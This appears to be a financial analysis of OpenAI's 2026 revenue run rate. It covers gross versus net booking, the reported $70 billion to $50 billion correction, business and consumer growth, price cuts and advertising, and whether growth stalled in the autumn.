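Sales that depend on usage are harder to project. A software company's bill can double when the company launches a popular feature built on OpenAI's models and fall to almost nothing when the company finishes a large job. To include this customer in its run rate, OpenAI has to assume the customer's recent spending will continue for a year.

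A price cut makes that assumption riskier. Suppose customers spend $30 million on a model in July, which gives a run rate of $360 million, and the seller lowers the price by 20% at the end of the month. Customers must then use the model 25% more to keep spending the same amount. OpenAI was in this position in August, after cutting prices at the end of July.

### OpenAI's method

OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. Forlini notes that companies may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. According to 董, some instead add up the value of their contracts for the next twelve months, including money that customers have agreed to pay but haven't paid yet.

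A hypothetical company's sales grow steadily by 20% a month, and its sales today, multiplied by 365, come to $50 billion. It would report a run rate of about $46 billion if it multiplied the past month's sales by twelve, and about $39 billion if it multiplied the past quarter's sales by four.

Landymore still gives the fullest description of OpenAI's method. He says the company adds subscription income from a period such as a month or a quarter to usage projected from recent data. This is compatible with the four-week formula reported in March, but OpenAI has confirmed neither account. It is also unclear whether the August figure excluded licensing revenue, as the June 2025 figure did.

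### Gross and net booking

A bigger uncertainty is how OpenAI counts sales made through other companies. Many businesses buy AI models from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing power. The customer pays the cloud provider, which keeps part of the payment and passes the rest to the model's developer. The developer can count the whole payment as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense, which is called **gross booking**, or count only its own share as revenue, which is called **net booking**.

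Mills explains the difference with an example from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic's method lets it record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales.

Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of every dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. On McKenna's $100 sale, Anthropic would keep $84. Gross booking gives it $100 in revenue and a $16 expense, while net booking would give it $84 in revenue and no such expense. If the service costs $60 to run, Anthropic makes a $24 profit either way.

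The choice of method still affects what investors think a company is worth. An investor who values a company at 25 times its revenue would add $2,500 for this sale under gross booking and $2,100 under net booking. The profit margin also changes, because the same $24 of profit is 24% of gross revenue but about 29% of net revenue. A company that books gross therefore looks larger and less profitable.

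According to McKenna, which number a company reports depends on how it views its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. US accounting rules do not let companies simply pick the larger number. A bookshop that sells a novel for $20 records $20 because it has the book and must hand it over, while a website that passes the order to the bookshop for a $2 commission records $2.

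AI models sold through cloud providers can fall between these cases. The developer makes the model, but the provider may run it on its own computers, send the bill and deal with complaints. 董 reports that Anthropic regards Amazon and other cloud companies as distribution channels for its own product, so it counts the whole sale. OpenAI counts only the share it receives from Microsoft and other partners. Mills says both companies comply with US accounting rules. Their contracts with the cloud providers probably differ, so both could be using the right method.

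Reuters describes OpenAI's practice slightly differently, reporting that the company does not include revenue from sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI leaves even its own share of those sales out of its run rate. Mills and Bloomberg both describe net booking, which is more likely, though a company can exclude revenue from its run rate even if it must include that revenue in its accounts.

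### From $70 billion to $50 billion

Few people outside the two companies paid much attention to this difference until the autumn. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that the company's run rate was nearing $70 billion and had grown more than 70% since the start of July. Anthropic's most recent reported figure was $65 billion, from the end of July, so OpenAI seemed to have almost caught up.

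The new figure of $70 billion was hard to reconcile with the $40 billion Bloomberg had reported in August. To get from $40 billion in the middle of August to $70 billion at the end of September, OpenAI would have had to grow by more than 40% a month. That is about twice its growth rate in July, which was already an exceptional month.

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its September run rate was almost $50 billion. Reuters confirmed the figure the same day, citing one unnamed person, and said OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Mills also published the lower figure that day and traced the $70 billion to an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

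Investors had wanted a number for OpenAI that they could compare directly with Anthropic's. They had good reason to, since at 25 times revenue, an extra $20 billion in run rate would add $500 billion to a company's value.

Reports differ on who produced the higher figure of $70 billion, which circulated for nine days before the lower one appeared. Reuters reported that OpenAI had given it to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes it to the company. Bloomberg attributed it to investors who had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI's sales, and *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) repeats that explanation. Both versions could be partly true if OpenAI supplied a grossed-up estimate because investors asked for one.

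Technology shares fell on the day of the correction, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The Nasdaq 100, which is dominated by large technology companies, fell 1.4%, and an index of chip makers fell 3.4%, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*. Bloomberg blamed the confusion over OpenAI's revenue for only part of the fall.

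Investors who knew that the $70 billion was a gross figure learned little from the lower one. But those who had compared the $70 billion with August's $40 billion thought OpenAI had grown by 75% in about seven weeks, and now learned that the increase was closer to 25%. It was reasonable for them to respond by selling shares in OpenAI's suppliers.

The size of the correction is puzzling. Switching OpenAI to gross booking supposedly raised its run rate by 40%, but switching Anthropic to net booking would lower its revenue by only about 8%, because cloud partners accounted for about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and keep 16% of what customers pay. Anthropic's July run rate would fall from $65 billion to about $60 billion if the cloud share hadn't changed.

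If OpenAI's partners kept 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's do, a $20 billion difference would require customers to spend $125 billion a year through them, more than OpenAI's entire gross run rate. If OpenAI received only a fifth of each partner sale, $25 billion in customer spending would be enough. So either OpenAI keeps much less of each sale than Anthropic does, or the $70 billion estimate was too high. The second explanation is plausible because 董 reports that investors who tried to convert the figures concluded they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

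### Whether the August figure was gross or net

Nobody has reported whether the $40 billion was gross or net. Bloomberg cautioned in August about comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, and 鲍 repeats the caution in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*. This is weak evidence that the figure was net, since the main known difference between the companies would disappear if it were gross.

OpenAI's growth rates provide a better test. Speaking at a Goldman Sachs conference, Friar, like Brockman, put July's growth at about 20%, according to 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. On 19 August she told employees that the run rate had risen 35% so far that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). By the end of September it had risen more than 70% since the start of July. The run rate at the start of July can be calculated from the September figure and that growth,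 and the other two percentages then give its level at the end of July and in mid-August.

"More than 70%" could mean anything up to about 77%, because most people would call a higher figure "nearly 80%". The growth rate could also be gross rather than net, since Mills reported it alongside the gross figure. Most purchases through cloud partners probably come from businesses, and OpenAI's business sales were growing faster than its other sales, so net growth may have been lower than gross growth. The table therefore includes a case with 60% growth. All of its estimates are the author's arithmetic, and neither OpenAI nor any news outlet has confirmed them.

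| Basis and growth from July to September | Start of July | End of July | 19 August | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net, 60% | $31 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| Net, 70% | $29 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Net, 77% | $28 billion | $34 billion | $38 billion | $50 billion |
| Gross, 70% | $41 billion | $49 billion | $56 billion | $70 billion |
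| Gross, 77% | $40 billion | $47 billion | $53 billion | $70 billion |

The gross figures fit the August report poorly. On a gross basis, OpenAI's run rate was already about $40 billion at the start of July and had passed $50 billion by mid-August. Someone who knew the finances would be unlikely to describe that as "more than $40 billion" unless their information was six weeks old.

Net booking fits better, but not perfectly. With growth of 70% to 77% over the quarter, the run rate was only $34 billion or $35 billion at the end of July. It would have needed to grow another 13% to 18% in less than two weeks to reach $40 billion by 13 August, which looks unlikely based on July's growth rate alone.

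Friar's 35% figure narrows the gap because it implies that the run rate grew by about 12% between the end of July and 19 August. If that growth was even, the run rate was $37 billion or $38 billion on the day of Bloomberg's report, close enough to $40 billion that rounding or a shorter measuring period could explain the difference. If net growth over the quarter was 60%, the run rate was already just over $40 billion on 13 August, which would eliminate the gap.

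This reading requires the $40 billion to describe the middle of August rather than the end of July. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), another Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story, supports the later date by describing the number as an extrapolation from OpenAI's current performance. 中新经纬's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report on the 19 August staff meeting, also supports it, reporting that the run rate had recently passed $40 billion. If the run rate grew 35% to reach $40 billion, it was just under $30 billion in July, which is almost exactly what the net figures give with growth of 70%.

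中新经纬's wording could mean growth from one month or quarter to the next, but PYMNTS and 龙's *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态* both give 35% as the increase so far that quarter.

### Comparing the run rate with the accounts

OpenAI's quarterly revenue is a separate check on the starting point. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, equivalent to annual rates of $22.8 billion and $26.8 billion. These rates are quarterly averages, so they best describe mid-February and mid-May. If revenue kept growing at the same pace for another six weeks, the annual rate at the end of June was about $29 billion.

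That matches the net estimate for the start of July and is far below the gross estimate of about $40 billion. The same method gives about $24 billion for the middle of March, which matches the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced at the end of that month. At least in the spring, OpenAI's run rate seems to have been close to the revenue in its accounts.

A run rate of $29 billion at the end of June also removes most of the mismatch between OpenAI's growth claims and its second-quarter results. June's run rate works out to $33 billion only if OpenAI had reached $40 billion by the end of July. If OpenAI reached it two weeks later, June's run rate was much closer to the $26.8 billion implied by the quarter's revenue, and ordinary growth during the quarter explains the difference.

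Friar's remark in July that the month had exceeded the whole second quarter also makes sense on this basis. OpenAI would have added about $4 billion to its run rate in the second quarter and about $6 billion in July. 赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, also took her to mean the amount added, but started from an outside estimate that the run rate was already $42 billion in June. 赵 therefore put the July run rate at nearly $60 billion, two weeks before Bloomberg reported $40 billion.

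Landymore's report of 50% growth between the second and third quarters provides a less certain check. If he means recognised revenue, OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. That rate is an average for July to September, so it best describes mid-August, when Bloomberg reported the $40 billion. But Landymore may mean growth in the run rate, which would conflict with the increase of more than 70% that Mills reports.

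The August run rate, the September correction and the quarterly accounts are reasonably consistent with each other if the $40 billion was net. If it was gross, OpenAI's gross run rate would have been about $40 billion both at the start of July and in mid-August, during its fastest reported growth of the year. This doesn't prove that the figure was net, because the growth rates come from OpenAI's management and from unnamed people who may have measured different things.

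In October, Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was forecasting about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, which implied little growth after September. OpenAI needed another $22.6 billion in the second half to meet that forecast. If it earned $10 billion in the third quarter, it would need about $12.6 billion in the fourth, roughly what a run rate of $50 billion produces with no further growth. Yet OpenAI was also telling investors that its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. A steady climb from $50 billion to $70 billion would bring in about $15 billion in the fourth quarter and more than $37 billion for the year. The $35 billion forecast may have been cautious, or OpenAI may have expected most of the increase to come in December. Some of the usage in its run rate may also never become recognised revenue.

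## Where the new revenue came from

Business customers supplied about three fifths of the growth that took OpenAI's run rate from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $40 billion in August 2026, and consumers supplied the rest. OpenAI has not published a breakdown by product, so this estimate relies on statements by Friar, the finance chief. On 14 August she told shareholders, "We entered the year at 60-40," with consumers as the larger part, and said enterprise revenue had since moved ahead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. On 10 November she described the two sides as equal, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of her Wall Street Journal interview.

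A 60-40 split of $21.4 billion is $12.8 billion from consumers and $8.6 billion from businesses, while an even split of $40 billion is $20 billion from each. Annualized revenue therefore rose by about $11.4 billion from businesses and about $7.2 billion from consumers.

The quarterly accounts support this. Friar said third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, with business revenue doubling from the previous quarter and consumer revenue growing 20%. If business and consumer revenue were each $5 billion in the third quarter, they were $2.5 billion and about $4.2 billion in the second. The total of $6.7 billion matches OpenAI's revenue for that quarter.

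| Period | Consumer revenue, annual rate | Business revenue, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $12.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 (average) | $16.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 (average) | $20 billion | $20 billion |

These amounts are calculated from Friar's rounded percentages, so any of them could be off by about a billion dollars, but the shift from consumers to businesses is much larger than that. Consumers supplied nearly three quarters of the growth up to the spring, and businesses supplied three quarters of it between the spring and August. The gains among business customers that some accounts attribute to 2026 as a whole came mainly that summer.

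The revenue is much harder to break down by product. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, API sales and advertising. Friar divided revenue only into business and consumer, so API sales to developers presumably count as business revenue and advertising as consumer revenue. The table shows what OpenAI or the press reported about the period up to the end of the third quarter.

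| Source of revenue | How customers pay | Reported size | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumer revenue | See below | About half of revenue (third quarter) | 20% in the third quarter |
| Consumer subscriptions | Flat monthly fee, $20 for the Plus plan | No dollar figure; more than 50 million subscribers (February) | Not reported |
| Advertising | Advertisers pay; users don't | $1 billion run rate (31 August) | Tenfold from March to August |
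| All business revenue | See below | About half of revenue (third quarter) | 32% in July; doubled in the third quarter |
| Enterprise contracts | Workplace subscriptions, with extra charges for heavy use | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sales to developers | By the amount of text the model processes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Codex | Through paid ChatGPT plans or by usage | Not reported | "Sharp rise" in demand, no number (August) |
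| ChatGPT Work | Not reported separately | Not reported | "Sharp rise" in demand, no number (August) |

The rows also overlap. When a company uses Codex through its workplace subscription, the same payment covers both an enterprise contract and a coding agent, so even OpenAI might struggle to calculate a separate total for each product.

### Business customers

The 32% growth in July is well supported, though every version of the figure comes from OpenAI's management. Bloomberg took it from an internal memo, and Friar later repeated it at the Goldman Sachs conference, where she said the total run rate had grown 20% in the same month, according to 杨.

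IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, gives the 20% as the growth of consumer revenue alone, citing a presentation that CNBC had seen. If consumer revenue had grown 20% and business revenue 32%, total revenue would have grown about 25%. That is consistent with Brockman's "more than 20%", but it contradicts Friar's statement at the conference that total revenue grew 20%. Friar's figure is more likely to be right, because she was speaking on the record and IT之家 was describing a slide secondhand. Her figure implies that consumer revenue grew only about 11% in July.

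For the whole quarter, Mills reported that the run rate from business customers had grown more than 100% since the start of July. Friar's statement that business revenue doubled is slightly different because it compares one quarter's sales with the previous quarter's. An increase of 107% would fit both statements, but neither Mills nor Friar gave a number that exact. Friar's version is safer because it agrees with the quarterly accounts, while Mills published hers alongside the $70 billion run rate, which counted partner sales differently.

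Business revenue grew fastest in July, when it rose 32%, and kept growing quickly afterward. To double over the quarter, it had to rise another 52% across August and September, or about 23% a month.

Friar's claim that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by 14 August is also plausible. If businesses supplied half of September's $50 billion run rate and their spending had doubled since the start of July, their share was about 43% at the start of July. At July's growth rates, it would have been about 47% by the end of July and close to half by mid-August. OpenAI had not expected business revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year.

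Quartz reported that Friar and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, credited July's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex. For the full quarter, Friar credited coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, a set of AI assistants for companies, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). She also said that OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, but she didn't give the starting amount.

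OpenAI may have been slow to win business customers partly because it had limited ways to reach them. Friar said its contract with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had held it back from selling through other cloud providers, and that Anthropic's success had shown her what deals with those providers could do. She expected such deals to help OpenAI considerably in 2027. If she is right, some of the growth in business sales is a one-time gain from reaching customers who already wanted the product.

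Workplace subscriptions are probably the most durable part of OpenAI's business revenue. A company that has bought ChatGPT for thousands of employees has usually committed for some time, and leaving would require it to move its files and retrain its staff. Charges for extra use are less secure, because the company can reduce that use without cancelling its subscriptions.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

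Coding agents can bring in far more money per customer than chatbots because they do far more work for each request. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, a coding agent reads a project's files, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. At each step, the model reprocesses its instructions and much of its earlier work.

Suppose a chat question requires the model to read 500 words and write 300, while a coding task takes 100 steps, each of which requires it to read 10,000 words and write 300. For the coding task, the model writes 100 times as much and reads 2,000 times as much. The bill is much larger, though less than 2,000 times as large, because model developers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed.

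The best evidence about actual customers comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose spending figures when it listed its shares. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (袁, 2026), a Chinese analysis of OpenAI's finances, cites figures for the third quarter of 2026. Users of Anthropic's enterprise plan who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This overstates the typical difference, since it compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average user who didn't use it. Even so, a customer who spends $1,500 a month brings in as much revenue as 75 people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus.

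OpenAI's own employees use agents even more heavily. In October, its median researcher used agents for work that would have cost $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. For one researcher in ten, it would have cost $23,000 or more. These employees don't pay for their usage, so it is poor evidence of what customers would spend. But it suggests that demand for agents' work isn't limited by how fast people can type questions.

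ChatGPT Work could raise spending in the same way, because it also carries out long tasks, such as preparing a report from many documents. PYMNTS reported a sharp rise in demand for both agents in August. No public data separates what customers paid for either agent from the rest of OpenAI's business revenue, so outsiders can't check Friar's and Taylor's account of where July's new revenue came from.

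High bills also give customers a reason to leave. According to 赵, Taylor told employees in July that some heavy Claude Code users had ended up with very large bills and begun looking for alternatives. Taylor meant this as good news for Codex, but companies with large Codex bills have the same reason to look elsewhere. Leaving is fairly easy because customers own the code an agent writes for them, and another company's agent can continue working on it.

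Spending on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one connection, shows how quickly usage can shift. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, accounted for 23.9% of estimated spending there at one point after its release. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, accounted for only 5.9% the same number of days after its own release, according to 袁. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more than most, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Each percentage also covers a single model, so it leaves out customers who stayed with an older OpenAI model. Still, revenue that can shrink this much between two releases is a weak basis for projecting a year's sales.

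### The price cuts

OpenAI cut some prices at the end of July to attract developers who were watching their costs. According to 财闻's *ARR或飙至400亿美元，OpenAI营收翻倍，企业业务成为增长核心引擎* (2026), the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-sized model, fell by 20%, and that of Luna, the smallest, fell by 80%. OpenAI didn't announce a cut for Sol, the most capable of the three, but added a fast mode that runs 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. On 13 August it began testing an even faster mode with selected customers.

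To earn as much as before, OpenAI needed Terra's customers to use the model 25% more and Luna's customers to use it five times as much. A fivefold increase is conceivable for a very cheap model, since a company that had used it to sort only complaints might start using it to sort every incoming email.

Customers can also respond to the price cuts by switching models. Suppose a developer spends $100 a month, with $50 on Sol, $30 on Terra and $20 on Luna. With no change in use, the cuts reduce the bill to $78. The bill falls further if the developer moves half of the Sol work to Terra because Terra is now cheaper, but rises if the developer brings in work from a rival because of the lower prices. OpenAI hasn't published usage by model, so nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

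The cuts came at the end of July, too late to have caused that month's 20% growth in the run rate. They also didn't obviously slow growth afterwards. The run rate grew about 12% between the end of July and 19 August, which is roughly 21% a month and close to July's pace.

Bloomberg later named "aggressive price cuts", new models and agents among the reasons OpenAI had regained momentum (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The cuts may well have helped, but OpenAI was releasing new products at the same time, so a customer who arrived in August could have come for the price, the new model or both. Growth that depends on low prices is also easier for rivals to take away, because they can cut their own prices.

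### Consumer subscriptions

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month regardless of usage. At the end of 2025, consumer revenue was running at about $12.8 billion a year, and two months later OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers. That works out to about $21 a month per subscriber, so most of the money probably came from people on plans priced close to Plus.

A flat fee makes revenue steady but limits how fast it can grow. Someone who starts using ChatGPT for hours a day costs OpenAI more to serve but pays no more unless they upgrade. Consumer revenue therefore grows mainly when more people subscribe or move to a more expensive plan.

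OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, a figure Friar had already mentioned on 10 November. The total is not quite double February's, because the 50 million reported then counted only consumers, while the new figure includes people on business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI had also reported more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Adding the two February figures gives about 59 million, so the total grew by roughly 70% in nine months, which is still fast for a subscription business of this size.

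About one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users now pays. The day after the announcement, Brockman told employees that "time-discounted revenue" would replace user numbers as the company's most important measure before its listing. The new measure favours work that brings in money soon, according to 袁.

Mills reported in September that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Consumers paid about $5 billion in the quarter and about $7.8 billion in 2025 (60% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue), so the claim can't refer to total consumer revenue.

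The claim also fails if "added" refers to growth in recognised revenue. Consumer revenue was only about $0.8 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. OpenAI's total revenue grew by more than $7 billion in 2025, since its run rate was only about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and consumers supplied most of its revenue.

The run rate from business customers could have doubled since the start of July. Consumers supplied half of September's $50 billion run rate, or $25 billion. If businesses supplied the other $25 billion, and that was double their July figure, they started at $12.5 billion. The total at the start of July was about $29 billion, which leaves about $16.5 billion for consumers. The consumer run rate would then have risen by about $8.5 billion in three months.

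For the claim to hold, consumer revenue would have to have grown by less than $8.5 billion in 2025. It ended the year at a rate of $12.8 billion, so it would have to have started at more than $4.3 billion, nearly 80% of OpenAI's total run rate at the end of 2024. That share is high, but possible for a company that began by selling subscriptions to individuals. The claim is just about consistent with the other figures if the even split applies to the end of September as well as to the whole quarter. It may also have the same problem as the report's $70 billion figure.

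Subscriptions are OpenAI's most dependable source of consumer revenue because they renew unless the customer cancels. A subscriber who finds a better chatbot may take months to get around to leaving, but this inertia doesn't bring in new subscribers. In October and November, both individuals and businesses increased their spending less than OpenAI had expected, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

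### Advertising

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. In 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". But in January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would show ads to some users in the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Strong growth pushes OpenAI past $20 billion in annualised revenue*. It launched them the next month, mainly for people on the free version and a low-priced plan.

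More than 600 advertisers had joined the advertising trial by late March, when it passed $100 million in annualised revenue. At first, advertisers bought space mostly with help from OpenAI or an agency. In May OpenAI introduced a tool that let American businesses buy ads themselves, which mattered most for companies too small to pay an agency, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By 31 August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and an advertising run rate of $1 billion, and it was opening the tool to buyers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

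Bloomberg named advertising as one of the causes of the growth it reported in August, but its contribution was small. OpenAI's run rate had risen by $18.6 billion since December, and even the full $1 billion that ads reached at the end of August is about 5% of that.

On 3 December Friar said the advertising run rate had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. OpenAI calculated the higher figure from a single day, Cyber Monday, according to 袁. That is one of the biggest days of the year for online shopping in the United States, when retailers are unusually willing to pay for ads. A $3 billion run rate means OpenAI took in about $8.2 million from ads that day, and it would earn $3 billion in a year only if every day were as good. Even then, advertising would supply about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

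OpenAI had told investors to expect much more, forecasting ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, as Axios reported in April. A $1 billion run rate reached in August adds little to 2026 revenue, though EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* describes the milestone as bringing that year's target closer. Even if ads had earned at the $1 billion rate from the day they launched and at the $3 billion rate from the start of September, they would bring in only about $1.55 billion in 2026. Assuming steady growth between the reported figures, the total would be closer to $1 billion, less than half of the forecast.

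Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of revenue and the one with the most room to grow. It brings in $3 billion a year, or less than $3 per non-paying user, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber. OpenAI could raise that amount by showing ads in more countries and more conversations. But advertisers can move their budgets as soon as they find a better option, and if too many ads drive people to another free chatbot, OpenAI loses both the ad revenue and some potential subscribers.

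## Whether the growth continued after August

OpenAI's run rate rose from the $40 billion Bloomberg reported on 13 August to roughly $50 billion at the end of September, and was still there at the end of November. This was a rise of a quarter in about three and a half months, a pace that would slightly more than double the run rate in a year. That is fast for a company of this size, but OpenAI had been tripling its revenue each year since the end of 2023.

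### The third quarter

The quarterly accounts confirm that growth was strong until September. Recognised revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the third-quarter rise as a rebound from a slower period.

Accounts differ on how much revenue had grown since the third quarter of 2025. Bloomberg's story, carried by The Straits Times, reports "nearly threefold" growth, while *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives 2.6 times. The lower figure fits OpenAI's other results better. OpenAI's revenue was about $8.8 billion in the second half of 2025. Given that total, if revenue tripled, it rose by more than 60% in the last quarter of 2025 and only 5% in the next quarter. At 2.6 times, those increases would be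 a more even 28% and 16%.

Most of the third quarter's revenue growth came from the surge that began in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, although 袁 links the growth to that model's popularity. GPT-6 Astra was on sale for only the last 27 of the quarter's 92 days. If the run rate had stopped rising at $40 billion on 13 August, third-quarter revenue would still have been about $9.3 billion, nearly 40% more than in the second quarter.

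The run rate grew by around 15% a month between 13 August and the end of September, compared with 20% in July. GPT-6 probably helped sustain this growth. According to 孙, demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's image models all increased API sales. ChatGPT also gained about 22 million paying users in the quarter, bringing the total to nearly 100 million.

### The year-end target

In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. That required growth of 40% in three months, or about 12% a month. This looked plausible, since the run rate had just grown by about 70% in one quarter. The target was also close to Epoch AI's older trend line, which puts OpenAI at about $68 billion at the end of 2026.

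On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal forecast. The newspaper cited unnamed people, only one of whom provided the comparison with the forecast.

If a run rate of $50 billion was 20% below forecast, the forecast was $62.5 billion. The press accounts don't make clear whether that forecast was for the end of November or the end of the year, but November is more likely. A company growing at a constant percentage rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November, almost exactly the forecast. If the forecast was for the end of the year, OpenAI's internal forecast was $7.5 billion lower than the one it had given investors.

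To reach $70 billion from there, OpenAI needed to add $20 billion to its run rate in December, about as much as it had added in the whole third quarter. That would be 40% growth in one month, twice July's rate. Growing at July's rate again would bring it to $60 billion.

OpenAI's accounts for 2026 will look better than its run rate. If sales stay at September's closing level through December, fourth-quarter revenue will still be 25% higher than third-quarter revenue. OpenAI can miss its run-rate target by a wide margin and still meet its October forecast of about $35 billion for 2026, which 袁 reports was about $5 billion above an earlier forecast. The shortfall matters more for 2027. If sales stay level that year, starting at a run rate of $50 billion instead of $70 billion would mean $20 billion less revenue.

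### How much two flat months can show

Both $50 billion figures are rounded. If the run rate was $48 billion at the end of September and $52 billion at the end of November, it would have grown by 8% in two months, a pace of about 60% a year, even though most people would call it flat. Rounding could hide growth of this size, but not the 25% that OpenAI's forecast required.

The two months show that July's pace of 20% a month didn't last. At that pace, OpenAI's run rate would have grown from $40 billion on 13 August to about $77 billion at the end of November.

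They are weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped growing for good, because its growth in 2026 came in bursts. The run rate grew only roughly 4% a month between February, when it passed $25 billion, and the end of June, when it was about $29 billion. A projection based on those months would have missed the summer surge. From the end of 2025 to the end of November 2026, a period that includes both slow spells and the surge, the run rate grew 2.3-fold.

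Flat revenue can also hide rising use if prices are falling.

### The reception of GPT-6.2

The Journal's sources blamed the flat revenue largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November in two versions, Astra and Sol. Some early testers criticized it harshly. According to 袁, the AI entrepreneur and investor Matt Shumer wrote that he had never given a model a bad review before, but that this one was almost unusable for really complex tasks. The developer Theo Browne published a long letter he had sent OpenAI during testing, explaining why he hated GPT-6.2 Astra. He preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although Forlini notes that he was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

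Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on the day of the release that the company still had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and work with. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same coding agent score that GPT-6 Astra had received two months earlier.

GPT-6.2 was available for only the last 14 of the 61 days in October and November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat before then. If the forecast had counted on a late jump to make up for a slow October, the model's reception can explain why OpenAI didn't get one.

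There is some evidence that growth had already stopped before the release. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors on 10 November that it had ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue. That figure was almost six weeks old, and OpenAI was trying to raise money, so it would have had good reason to mention a much higher October figure if it had one.

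### Cheaper and stronger rivals

Competition fits the timing better. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.1, on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence test, at 40% of the cost per task. That advantage lasted 19 days. The table lists the main releases that autumn, with details from 袁, 孙 and Forlini.

| Date | Model | Why it mattered for OpenAI's sales |
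|---|---|---|
| 4 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Matched Claude Fable 5.1 at 40% of the cost per task |
| 23 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Rivalled Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of its API price |
| 30 September | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | Matched GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost |
| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | API prices a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's |
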